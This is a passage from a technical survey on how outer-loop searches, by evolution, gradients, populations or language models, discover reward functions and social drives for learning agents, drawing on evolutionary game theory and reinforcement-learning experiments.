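Here x is the agent's action, y is its partner's, and π(x, y) is the agent's fitness. The term π(x, x) is the fitness the agent would have if its partner also chose x. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 does whatever would be best if everybody did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. In their main result, the stable degree of morality κ equals the assortment r.

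A rare newcomer meets an established agent, which plays x, with probability 1 − r, and meets its own type with probability r. If it plays z, its average fitness is (1 − r)π(z, x) + rπ(z, z), which is the moral formula with κ = r. Established agents that maximise this formula already play the best action available to a newcomer, so a newcomer can at most equal their fitness. Any other preference that leads to the same actions does equally well, because the argument depends only on behaviour.

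In the donation game, helping changes the selfish part of the formula by −(1 − κ) and the moral part by 2κ, for a total of 3κ − 1. A moral agent therefore helps under the same condition as an altruist with t = κ. In other games the two can differ. Alger and Weibull describe a game, suggested by Ariel Rubinstein, in which two people get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picks action A gets 2 and the one who picks B gets 1. Suppose a fully moral visitor arrives in a country where everyone picks A. Tossing a coin would be the best plan if everyone followed it, so the visitor tosses a coin, and half of the meetings yield nothing. An altruistic or selfish visitor would always pick B, which would be better for the locals.

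Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, argue that morality does not beat altruism in such cases. Some games in Alger and Weibull's framework have no equilibrium if agents cannot randomise. The moral type then counts as stable by default, because there are no equilibrium payoffs to compare. Akdeniz and colleagues fixed this in two ways, using a public goods game. If the moral agent judges each action separately and randomises only among equally good ones, it behaves differently from an altruist with the same weight, but altruists reach higher fitness and can invade. If it judges whole randomised plans, no other type can invade, but every equilibrium among moral agents is also an equilibrium among altruists. They found no case in which the moral type both behaves very differently from altruists and drives them out.

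This objection doesn't undermine the link between assortment and the weight on others, but it makes it risky to infer a moral motive from cooperative behaviour, since an altruist may behave in the same way. An outer loop could never find the moral preference if it searched only reward functions that take the two agents' actual payoffs as input. Such functions can express altruism, spite or inequity aversion, but they cannot express π(x, x), which is a hypothetical payoff.

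### Kinship and other sources of assortment

Kinship is the best understood source of assortment. Alger and Weibull calculate it for siblings, assuming that each child copies its preferences from one parent at random. If a child has a rare preference, almost certainly only one of its parents has it too. The child's sibling has an even chance of copying that same parent, so r = 1/2. For half-siblings, r = 1/4. In the donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3, selection therefore favours helping a full sibling but not a half-sibling.

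The calculation also works for preferences that children learn from their parents, and assortment can arise without family ties. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, a new ethics course changes the values of 40 business students in a class of 100, and half of all students go into business with a classmate after graduation. A student with the new values then meets another such student with probability 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.2. This probability is positive but too small to make helping worthwhile in the donation game.

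If agents can recognise members of their own group, Alger and Weibull predict that the stable degree of morality is positive towards insiders and zero towards outsiders, even though everyone's preferences are hidden. This is because agents with a new preference that arose in one group meet others who share it only within that group.

Animals that stay close to where they were born live among relatives without having to recognise them. Rosseau and colleagues modelled this with communities of genetically identical agents that could not tell their partners apart, and cooperation rose as links between communities became rarer. Their setup left out the competition between neighbours for food and space. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that in a simple model this competition exactly cancels the benefit of living near relatives, so staying close to home does not favour altruism. Simulations in which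 offspring settle next to their parents have to take this competition into account.

### Reciprocity without a social drive

Cooperation can also arise between unrelated agents that care only about themselves, if they meet again. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed agents that play the donation game repeatedly, remember the last round, and receive only their own payoffs as reward. Two agents that each cooperate until the other defects, and never cooperate again after that, can sustain cooperation if their discount factor γ is greater than c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. This threshold is 1/3 when c = 1 and b = 3, but occasional random actions can end the cooperation. A more forgiving rule is to cooperate if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defect otherwise. It requires γ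 > c/(b − c), or 1/2 in this game, and the simulated agents learned it reliably.

Reputation can sustain helping without repeated meetings between the same agents. Geng and colleagues found that helping only those in good standing is stable if γq > c/b, where q is the probability that an agent learns its partner's reputation. With γ = 0.9, agents must know their partner's reputation in at least 37 per cent of meetings.

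These conditions concern learning within a lifetime, so an outer loop that produces cooperation among agents with good memories and long horizons may not have found a social drive. A drive to return favours would be more useful to a bounded learner, such as one that discounts the future too heavily to learn the value of cooperating. Robert Trivers suggested in 1971 that gratitude, guilt and anger at cheats evolved to regulate exchanges of favours.

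### The dispute over group selection

In 1962 Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals breed less when food is short because groups that show such restraint outlast those that don't. George Williams and John Maynard Smith objected that an animal that bred freely would leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours, and that selfishness would usually take over a group long before the group died out. Most biologists accepted this objection. Later defenders, including Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson in 1998, argued that selection acts at several levels at once. On their view, altruism evolves if the advantage it gives a group over other groups outweighs the disadvantage to altruists within the group.

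The donation game can show both effects. Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with nine helpers and one selfish member, the other with one helper and nine selfish members. Everyone plays with random members of their own group. Within each group, selfish members score 1.33 more than helpers. Over the whole population, however, helpers average 1.4 and selfish members 0.6, because most helpers live among helpers. A supporter of multi-level selection would say that the difference between the groups outweighed the difference within them. A supporter of kin selection would calculate the assortment. Helpers meet a helper with probability 0.8 and selfish members do with probability 0.2, so r is the difference, 0.6. Then 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8, which is also the gap between the two averages.

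Many theorists conclude that the two approaches do the same calculation in different ways, but others disagree. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that Hamilton's approach holds only under narrow assumptions and explains nothing that ordinary natural selection does not. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply defending the generality of Hamilton's approach and its record of successful predictions.

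Vlerick notes that people give blood and money to strangers who will never repay them. Gintis, Bowles and colleagues argue in *Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* that neither kinship nor repayment easily explains what they call strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate and to punish those who don't, even at a personal loss. Supporters of group selection attribute it to competition between groups with different customs. Migration mixes the groups' genes, but the groups stay culturally distinct when migrants adopt local customs. Sceptics answer that our ancestors seldom dealt with people they would never see again, so generosity in an anonymous experiment may come from a drive that evolved for repeated dealings. The two sides accept the same arithmetic but disagree about how ancestral groups lived, so analysing the donation game can't settle the dispute.

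### Predictions for simulations

- If partners are random, meet once and cannot see each other's reward functions, the outer loop should produce selfish behaviour, however large the benefit of helping. In a small population, it may even produce slight spite. A lone newcomer among N agents never meets its own type, which makes r equal to −1/(N − 1).
- As assortment increases, helping should spread once rb > c. If costs and benefits vary between meetings, the weight on a partner's payoff should settle near r.
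- If agents can see each other's reward functions, social drives should appear even with random partners. The weight on the partner's payoff can become negative where one agent's effort lowers the other's return, and positive where it raises it.
- If agents meet repeatedly, remember their partners and value the future, they can learn to cooperate with the fitness-based reward alone.
- If agents recognise groups and new reward functions spread mainly within them, agents should place more weight on the payoffs of their own group than on those of outsiders.

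## Searches over reward functions for a single agent in small worlds

Before anyone looked for social drives, researchers asked whether an outer loop could find any useful drive. Most of them used worlds of a few dozen squares, small enough for a computer to try thousands of reward functions one by one. In the earliest well-known attempt, births and deaths in a population of simulated creatures determined the goals, without a list of candidates to try.

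### Inherited goals in Ackley and Littman's world

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Their creatures moved about a grid with plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees to hide in. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe how the creatures worked. Each had two small neural networks, which are formulas that turn inputs into outputs using adjustable weights. The evaluation network scored how good the creature's situation was, based on what it sensed, using inherited weights that stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the next move, starting from inherited weights that learning then changed.

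On each step, the learning algorithm compared the current evaluation with the previous one. If the evaluation had risen, the algorithm made the last action more likely in similar situations, and if it had fallen, less likely. A creature with enough energy reproduced, either alone or with a neighbour, and its offspring received copies of the inherited weights with small mutations. Creatures that ate and escaped the carnivores left more descendants, without anyone scoring them.

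The evaluation network differs from a reward function in that the creature's reward was the change in its evaluation. The rewards of a whole life therefore add up to the last evaluation minus the first, whatever happened in between. An inherited sense that it is good to be near food resembles the value estimates that other agents have to learn, so Singh and colleagues say that the simulation evolved secondary rewards directly.

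Ackley and Littman compared populations by how long they lasted before dying out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The original report gave few of the settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps. Their averages were:

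| Population | Mean survival in steps |
|---|---|
| evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| learning only | 1,015 |
| fixed weights, no evolution or learning | 905 |
| random walk | 864 |
| evolution only | 837 |

The order of the top two matches the original, but inheritance added only about 60 steps. Evolution without learning did slightly worse than walking at random. Selection had little time to work in 2,000 steps, so these figures are more informative about the value of learning than about that of evolved goals. The learner's design also mattered. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than the network populations that both learned and evolved.

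Mitchell and Forrest report that longer runs of the original experiment showed a change in the food-related genes that averages hide. In early generations, the genes for evaluating food were nearly the same in all creatures, while those for the starting weights of the action network varied. This suggests that selection was removing harmful mutations from the first set but not from the second. Later the pattern reversed. Creatures approached food from birth, and the genes that had made food rewarding began to vary.

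Ackley and Littman interpreted the reversal as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that animals first have to learn gradually becomes innate. A simple model by Hinton and Nowlan shows how this can happen without learned habits entering the genes. Each individual has 20 switches, and only one of the roughly one million settings brings any benefit. Genes fix some switches and leave others open, and the individual guesses at the open ones up to 1,000 times. Individuals with more switches correctly fixed find the setting sooner and leave more offspring, so correct genes become more common. Without the guessing, a nearly correct individual does no better than one that is mostly wrong, and the simulated evolution never found the setting.

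Once the right behaviour is innate, a faulty goal can persist because the behaviour no longer depends on it. Ackley and Littman called this shielding. They also ran one successful population far beyond the original time limit, and it eventually died out. The shift from goals to habits makes it harder to infer instincts from a simulation, because a drive that was essential while the creatures were learning a behaviour may have decayed by the time someone inspects their genes.

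The choice of score also matters, because the goals that suit an individual can differ from those that keep a population going. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* recounts that Ackley edited the genes of some evolved creatures so that they would use resources they had been missing. The edited creatures did better as individuals, but their populations were smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last 300 generations. This was an impression rather than a measurement.

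### Two boxes and 54,000 reward functions

It is hard to tell why a particular goal spread when goals, habits and population size all change together. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every agent with nothing learned and comparing reward functions directly. They scored each reward function by the average fitness of the agents that learned from it, as the optimal-reward equation requires.

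Their main experiment takes place on a six-by-six grid, which walls with gaps divide into four rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life, so there are six possible worlds. On each step, the agent can move in one of four directions (moves sometimes fail), open a box, or eat. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step, and the agent can eat the food only on that step. The box is then fully open and the food has escaped. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 on each step. A meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. Otherwise, the agent is hungry.

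The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for every combination of situation and action. It usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. After each step, it corrects the value of the action it took by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction is called the learning rate. All values start within 0.001 of zero.

The reward could depend only on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, which combine in seven possible ways. A reward function assigns each combination a number between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 such functions, which works out to fewer than five possible values per combination. They tested each function with the learning rate and amount of random exploration that suited it best among the settings they tried, so that no function would score poorly just because of badly chosen settings.

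They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, a crude stand-in for a childhood spent playing. In both, the best reward function led to more fitness than the best fitness-based one, which can distinguish only between being satiated and being hungry. The winning values were:

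| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
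| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

### Why opening a box became rewarding

Both winning functions favour opening a box, even though opening adds no fitness, because a meal takes two actions in the right order. An agent at a closed box that picks among its six actions at random will open it and then eat only one time in 36. Until it does, a fitness-based reward does not reinforce opening. The winning function in the constant condition gives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 as soon as a box is half-open, which a random choice achieves one time in six.

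In the step condition, the half-open states have a reward of −0.01, which is 0.04 better than any other hungry state. This difference leads the agent to spend the foodless half of its life learning to open boxes and move between them. When food appears, it immediately starts eating at nearly its full rate, whereas an agent with the fitness-based reward still has to learn how to get food from boxes. Singh and colleagues add that a bonus that wore off with experience would help here only if it lasted until the food arrived.

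The winning functions also give more reward for eating when both boxes are open. Agents that learned from them ran back and forth, eating from each box in turn. With the best fitness-based reward, agents mostly waited at one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. Walking to the other box takes fewer steps, so running between them yields more food. The experimenters chose the closing probability to give running this advantage. The result therefore shows that the search can find such a drive when it helps agents get more food, but not how often it would help in nature.

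Some reward functions gave agents too strong a liking for open boxes. These agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat, which reduced their fitness. To avoid this kind of failure, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to reward what they want done and not a way of doing it. Singh and colleagues agree with this advice for rewards that people write by hand. The advice isn't necessary for an outer loop, which tests each reward function over whole lives and discards those that distract the agent from eating.

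### Why hunger carried a penalty

Even the best fitness-based reward functions subtract 0.005 or 0.01 for each hungry step, because a small constant penalty makes the agent explore. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and a hungry step gives −0.01. Each time the agent tries an action without finding food, that action's value drops by about 0.001. After about three tries, its value is below that of every untried action, so the agent tries one of those instead. If a hungry step gives 0, the values hardly change, and the agent can keep repeating whichever action started with the highest value, even walking into a wall, until a random move interrupts it.

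Fitness-based reward functions that gave exactly 0 for hunger did far worse, and Singh and colleagues suggest this was because the agents explored too little. The penalty for hunger therefore compensates for a quirk of one learning algorithm. An agent whose table started with high values would explore without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence about why hunger is unpleasant for animals.

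### A reward for what the agent has not done lately

The second experiment in the same paper supports this reading. It uses the forager that plans thoroughly but expects food where it has eaten before, and the size of the hunger penalty makes no difference to this agent. The world is a three-by-three grid whose walls make each row a dead-end corridor. A worm lies out of sight at the end of one corridor, and after each meal a new one appears at the end of one of the other two.

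With the fitness-based reward, the agent ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. Each time it returns to the spot of its first meal and finds no worm, its estimated probability of finding one there falls but doesn't reach zero. In its model, untried actions have no effect. The agent therefore keeps returning to that spot, the only place where a worm can't appear until the agent has eaten somewhere else.

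Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on two things:

r = β_F φ_F + β_c (1 − 1/c)

Here φ_F is 1 when the agent is satiated and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second term is 0 for an action that the agent has just repeated, 0.5 after a gap of two steps, and 0.9 after a gap of ten. The weights β_F and β_c set how much each part counts. The results, averaged over 200 lives of 10,000 steps, were:

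| Reward | β_F | β_c | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| none (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A random agent beat the planner that used the fitness-based reward because it at least kept moving. The best reward function made the agent search persistently and systematically, though a better memory would have helped more. Based on a rough count of the distances, an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked could eat a worm about every nine steps, or more than 1,100 in a lifetime.

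The count c is part of the agent, not the outside world. The agent's internal machinery changes less from one world to the next than almost anything else, so an outer loop can rely on it. Singh and colleagues propose this as a reason why curiosity, surprise and the preference for novelty depend so much on internal states.

However, the researchers added the recency term because they expected it to produce systematic exploration, so the experiment doesn't show evolution inventing curiosity. The search only had to find the signs and ratio of the two weights, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change this agent's behavior. It found that recency should have a large weight.

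### What trying every candidate reveals about thirst

In their earlier experiment with food and water, Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The reward could depend on the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best-performing function gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, so thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04.

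Every candidate was scored, and the highest fitness reached at each size of the thirst penalty peaked sharply at 0.04. With a much larger penalty, agents drank so often that they missed meals. The full set of scores shows that fitness depends on the penalty, and roughly how large the penalty should be. A search that kept only its winner could not have shown this, because the winner's thirst penalty might have been an accident.

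Other values in the same reward function are less reliable. The function gave 1.0 for being satiated and thirsty but only 0.5 for being satiated and not thirsty. An agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, so it is satiated and thirsty only if thirst returns on the next step, which happens after about one meal in ten. Fitness probably depends little on the reward for such a rare state, so the higher value is weak evidence that food should be more rewarding when the agent needs water.

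Trying every candidate quickly becomes impossible as the reward function gains inputs. If the reward in the boxes world could also depend on which of the 36 squares the agent occupied, there would be 7 × 36 = 252 numbers to set. With five possible values for each, there would be about 10¹⁷⁶ reward functions.

### Evolving the reward function as a program

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which starts with a population of random programs and builds each new generation by altering and recombining the more successful ones. Each program computed a reward from the state of the world, and its score was the fitness of agents that learned from that reward. The programming language can in principle express any computable function, so the experimenter doesn't have to list the permitted values.

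Niekum used the food-and-water world. When the programs received only hunger and thirst as inputs, the best one led to higher fitness than the best reward function from the exhaustive search with the same inputs. Niekum attributes this to evolution being able to choose rewards between the values on the earlier list. A second search also gave the programs the agent's two coordinates. It lagged behind the smaller search for about ten generations, then overtook it and finished slightly better. The locations of food and water differ between worlds, so the reward could not simply specify where they were. The coordinates may have helped because both are always in corners, but the fitness curves alone can't confirm this.

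Two further searches added useless inputs, two random numbers in one and four in the other. Progress slowed only a little, which suggests that genetic programming can find relevant inputs among irrelevant ones. Niekum presents these as early results from a deliberately small test. The fuller study by Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, also covers environments that change over time.

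Genetic programming searches a wider range of reward functions, but the experimenter still limits what it can find by choosing the programs' inputs. The programs could combine hunger, thirst and position in any way, but they could not reward an agent for doing something it had not done recently, because their inputs did not include a record of its past actions. The experimenter's choice of world also limits the search. The experiments with boxes, worms and water all used worlds with a single agent, so no search over their reward functions could discover social drives such as a taste for company or a dislike of unfairness.

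## Reward functions learned by gradient, by large populations and by language models

A reward function that uses a neural network to process a video-game screen can have more than a million weights, too many to try every combination. Some researchers calculate how to adjust all the weights at once. Others breed large populations of agents, search through short programs, or have a language model write the reward function as code. These methods differ in how much of an agent's life they take into account and how much their designers decide beforehand. Both differences affect which drives the methods can find.

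### One meta-gradient update, step by step

In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed how to improve a reward function by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises fitness fastest. Their method worked only for agents that plan with a given model of the world. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended it to agents that learn from experience.

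Their agent contains two sets of numbers. The first, θ, determines its policy, and the second, η, determines its intrinsic reward. The score in the game serves as fitness. Each round of learning goes as follows:

1. The agent plays with its current policy and records what happens.
2. It adjusts θ so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The reward here is the game score plus a weighted intrinsic reward. Call the new policy θ′.
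3. The algorithm estimates how a small change in θ′ would affect fitness, ignoring the intrinsic reward.
4. It works out how θ′ would have differed if η had been slightly different.
5. It multiplies the two results and moves η a small step in the direction that raises fitness.

Step 5 uses the chain rule. If J is the fitness expected from the new policy, then

∂J/∂η = ∂J/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂η

This product is the meta-gradient. Step 3 would normally require the agent to play again with its new policy. To save time, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old recording and give more weight to actions that the new policy makes more likely.

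In an invented example with one policy parameter, θ, and one reward parameter, η, an agent at a closed box can open it, which leads to a meal worth 1 unit of fitness, or walk away, which leads to nothing. It opens the box with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at one half. The agent learns only from an intrinsic reward, which is η = 0.2 for opening the box and 0 for walking away. With a learning rate of 1, the average update adds p(1 − p)η = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to θ.

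The new policy opens the box slightly more often. A small increase in θ′ would raise fitness by about 0.25 times that increase, and a small increase in η would have raised θ′ by 0.25 times that increase. The meta-gradient is therefore about 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06, and a full step takes η from 0.2 to 0.26. If the box had held poison worth −1, the first factor would have been negative and η would have fallen. With a million weights, the same calculation gives the direction in which to change each weight after every batch of experience.

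Agents with a learned intrinsic reward outscored ordinary agents on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. The comparison somewhat favours the learned reward, because Zheng and colleagues reported the best of several settings for it but left the ordinary agent at its defaults. They also tested five simulated robots that received their fitness score only every 20 steps. The learned reward helped four of them and made the fifth, a four-legged "ant", worse. Three robots did about as well when they learned from the intrinsic reward alone, so it must have contained much of the information about the task.

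However, the calculation covers only the next policy update. In the boxes world where there is no food for the first half of life, fitness would stay at zero during that half, so the meta-gradient would also be zero and could not favour practising on empty boxes. The reward function also developed alongside a single agent on a single task, so it was closer to an acquired taste than to an instinct, which has to be useful to a newborn.

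### Rewards trained over many lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, dealt with both problems. Each agent began life with a random policy and a new task and learned from the intrinsic reward alone, and only the reward function carried over to the next life. Following the derivative through thousands of policy updates would have taken too much computation, so they followed it through only five and trained a second network to estimate the fitness still to come.

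The reward function was a recurrent network, a type of network with memory, and it read the whole history of the agent's life so far, including the fitness gained. Its weights stayed fixed when the researchers tested it on new agents, but the reward for a given event could change as the history grew. They used four small grid worlds:

- In the first, an invisible goal stayed in one square for the agent's whole life. The reward function encouraged the agent to visit new squares until it found the goal, and afterwards to go straight back there. Two standard curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.
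- In the second, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with new values in each life. The reward function punished going to B, encouraged the agent to try A and C once each, and then favoured the better one.
- The third added a key, worth nothing in itself, that the agent needed to open boxes containing these prizes. Agents that learned from fitness alone never learned to open a box. The reward function led new agents to fetch the key first.
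- In the fourth, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes (an episode is one short attempt at the task). A few episodes before each swap, the reward function began to punish the agent's current habit. This made its behaviour more random, and it adapted faster when the swap came.

The preference for unvisited squares arose without a term for novelty, unlike the recency bonus that Singh and colleagues supplied by hand, and it disappeared when it was no longer useful. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers based the reward function on only the present moment. It also dropped in the three worlds with objects when they scored single episodes instead of whole lives, because trying an unknown object can ruin one episode while improving the rest of the life.

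The reward functions' memory makes them harder to interpret as instincts. The agent kept nothing from earlier episodes except the changes learning had made to its policy, whereas the reward function could store which squares the agent had visited and which prize was best. Some of what looks like an innate drive in these experiments is therefore learning by the reward function during the agent's life.

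The same reward functions also worked for agents unlike those used in the search. Zheng and colleagues swapped the effects of left and right and of up and down, added diagonal moves, and replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning. New agents still learned from the reward because it depended on where they ended up, not on which action they took. The researchers also trained networks that passed on a ready-made policy. One of these did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, since it didn't have to start from random behaviour, but the inherited policies did poorly when the actions had different effects. An agent that inherits goals thus learns more slowly than one that inherits habits, but it can still learn after some changes to its body. Later tests found other changes that made learned rewards fail.

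### Thirteen weights in a population of thirty

A population of agents can also search a large space of reward functions, without using gradients for the search. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, selected among reward functions in a population of 30 agents. The agents played capture the flag in teams of two, on a new map each game. A team scores by carrying the other team's flag home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base.

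Fitness meant winning the match, which gave very little information about the thousands of actions in it. Agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues gave each agent its own weights for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, being tagged, or a teammate capturing the flag. The agent learned from the weighted events, while the outer loop compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning. An agent that fell too far behind copied the better agent's policy and weights. Each copied weight then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down, with no further changes for 1,000 games.

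Early in training, which lasted about 450,000 games per agent, agents gave a large weight to picking up the flag. Later this weight fell, the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture doubled, and agents spent more time defending their base. In tournaments, the agents won more often than strong human players. In a version of the game without opponents, a pair of agents trained on the game's standard points scored 14 flags per match, while a pair that differed only in having evolved weights scored 23.

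This resembles an early search for a social drive in that three of the 13 events were successes of a teammate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports a survey that found the agents more collaborative than the human participants. But the designers had already decided that a teammate's success was good. They chose each weight's starting sign, and multiplying by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes it. The search could therefore make agents nearly indifferent to a teammate's capture but not make them dislike it. Teammates also won and lost together, so helping one required no sacrifice of fitness.

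The copying also differs from biological inheritance because an agent that copied a better agent's weights acquired everything that agent had learned. The final weights suited experienced players late in training, and an untrained agent might need those from early in training.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, judged that this kind of evolution required too much computation and used gradients to adjust similar event weights. They change the weights to reduce the angle between the direction in which fitness would push the policy and the direction in which the weighted events push it. They aim to speed up learning without changing the best policy. However, some limited agents, such as the forager that kept returning to an empty corridor, need a reward that does change the best policy.

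### A search through curiosity programs

The winning weights in capture the flag are easy to read because the designers named the events. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues wanted readable rewards that did not refer to particular objects, so that one reward could work in very different worlds. They searched over programs of at most seven operations, built from components such as small neural networks, memory buffers and measures of distance.

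After removing duplicates and programs that could not work, Alet and colleagues had about 52,000 candidates. They tried 26,000 of them in 13 days of GPU time, starting with those that resembled earlier successes and stopping runs that fell behind. Only about 0.5 per cent of the programs were clearly better than the rest. The best one uses five operations. It trains a network to guess, from the state the agent has just reached, which action the agent took, and the guesses come to imitate the agent's habits. The program then compares the guesses for the old and new states and gives a high reward when they differ, so the agent gains by moving between places where it tends to act differently. The researchers believe nobody had proposed this before. Another successful design took them some effort to understand.

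A second search looked for a way to combine curiosity with the reward from the task. The best formula was

r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r] / (1 + i)

where i is the curiosity reward, r the task reward, t the agent's age and T its lifespan. At birth t is 0, so the formula reduces to i and the agent is driven by curiosity alone. The task reward gains influence with age. This resembles the playful childhood in the boxes experiment, although here the researchers had supplied age as an input.

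The researchers chose the curiosity programs in a simple grid world and then tested them on two simulated control tasks and two simulated robots. On the robots, the best 16 programs did about as well as three published curiosity methods and much better than constant or random bonuses. However, the search built its programs from components of curiosity methods that people had already designed, and it scored them in the grid world by the number of different squares visited. The experiment shows that a search can find good ways to explore, but it did not test whether selection for food or survival would produce curiosity.

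### When the outer loop writes the learning rule

All these searches change the reward while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) instead searched for the algorithm, with the reward fixed. They trained a network to decide both what an agent should predict and how it should update itself from those predictions. The search was not given the concept of a value estimate and found its own alternative. Although the rule was trained only on toy worlds, agents using it could also learn to play Atari games.

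*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), the successor to this work, describes a learning rule discovered from the experience of a population of agents in many complex environments. The rule outperformed existing hand-designed rules on the Atari benchmark and also worked in games it had not been trained on. It became stronger when trained on more varied environments. It relies on predictions of events such as large rewards, and of how random the agent's policy is about to become.

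Some instincts may belong in the learning rule rather than the reward function. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported that rats readily learn to avoid a taste that preceded illness, but hardly learn to avoid a light and a noise that preceded it. The difference could lie in which associations the rats learn easily, even if their reward function treats the taste and the light the same way. A search over reward functions alone cannot produce that kind of difference.

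An outer loop that can improve the learning rule may make some of the drives that reward searches find unnecessary, because a solitary agent gains from such drives only if it learns imperfectly. Evolution could change both the reward and the learning rule, so a search over rewards with a fixed and rather poor learner probably exaggerates how much of instinct consists of reward. This objection applies less to social drives, because assortment can make helping worthwhile even for agents that learn perfectly. But if the outer loop can change the learning rule, a tendency to help could end up there, where it would be hard to recognise.

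### Reward code from language models

Language models can search for reward functions and write them in a form people can read. In the best-known early example, *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the source code of a simulated world and a description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand. The model wrote 16 reward functions as computer code. A new agent learned from each one and was scored on a separate measure of success. The model then received the best code and a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. After five rounds, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

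A language model can supply informed mutations for the two-loop procedure. In *REvolve* (2025), Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues kept a population of reward functions, which a language model altered and recombined. People compared videos of the resulting behaviour, and their choices served as the measure of fitness. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to learning rules. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has also produced new learning algorithms for games with hidden information.

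If such a search produced guilt or a dislike of unfairness, it would be hard to call this a rediscovery, because the language model was trained on novels, psychology textbooks and probably the papers on evolved rewards. It could propose these drives before any agent had been trained. A language model can also supply useful motives without an outer loop. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had a language model choose between pairs of messages from the game NetHack and turned its choices into a reward. Agents trained on this reward alone got higher game scores than agents trained directly on the score.

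Human ideas also entered the other searches, through the signs of the weights in capture the flag and the components of the curiosity programs. Those assumptions can be inspected, for example by listing the 52,000 curiosity programs and seeing which drives they could express. No such list can be made of the reward functions a language model was likely to write.

If a drive survives selection, that shows it helps this learner in this world, because the agents' fitness doesn't depend on where the idea came from. It doesn't show that a search without human knowledge would have found the drive. Experimenters could reduce the influence of that knowledge by replacing telling names such as "partner" and "food" with arbitrary labels, and could measure it by recording what the model proposes before it receives any scores. They could also run the search in worlds where theory predicts that helping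 lowers fitness. If the model proposes kindness as often in those worlds as in others, and only selection removes it, then the proposals come from the model's training text and the differences in survival come from the worlds.

### Cost, readability and horizon

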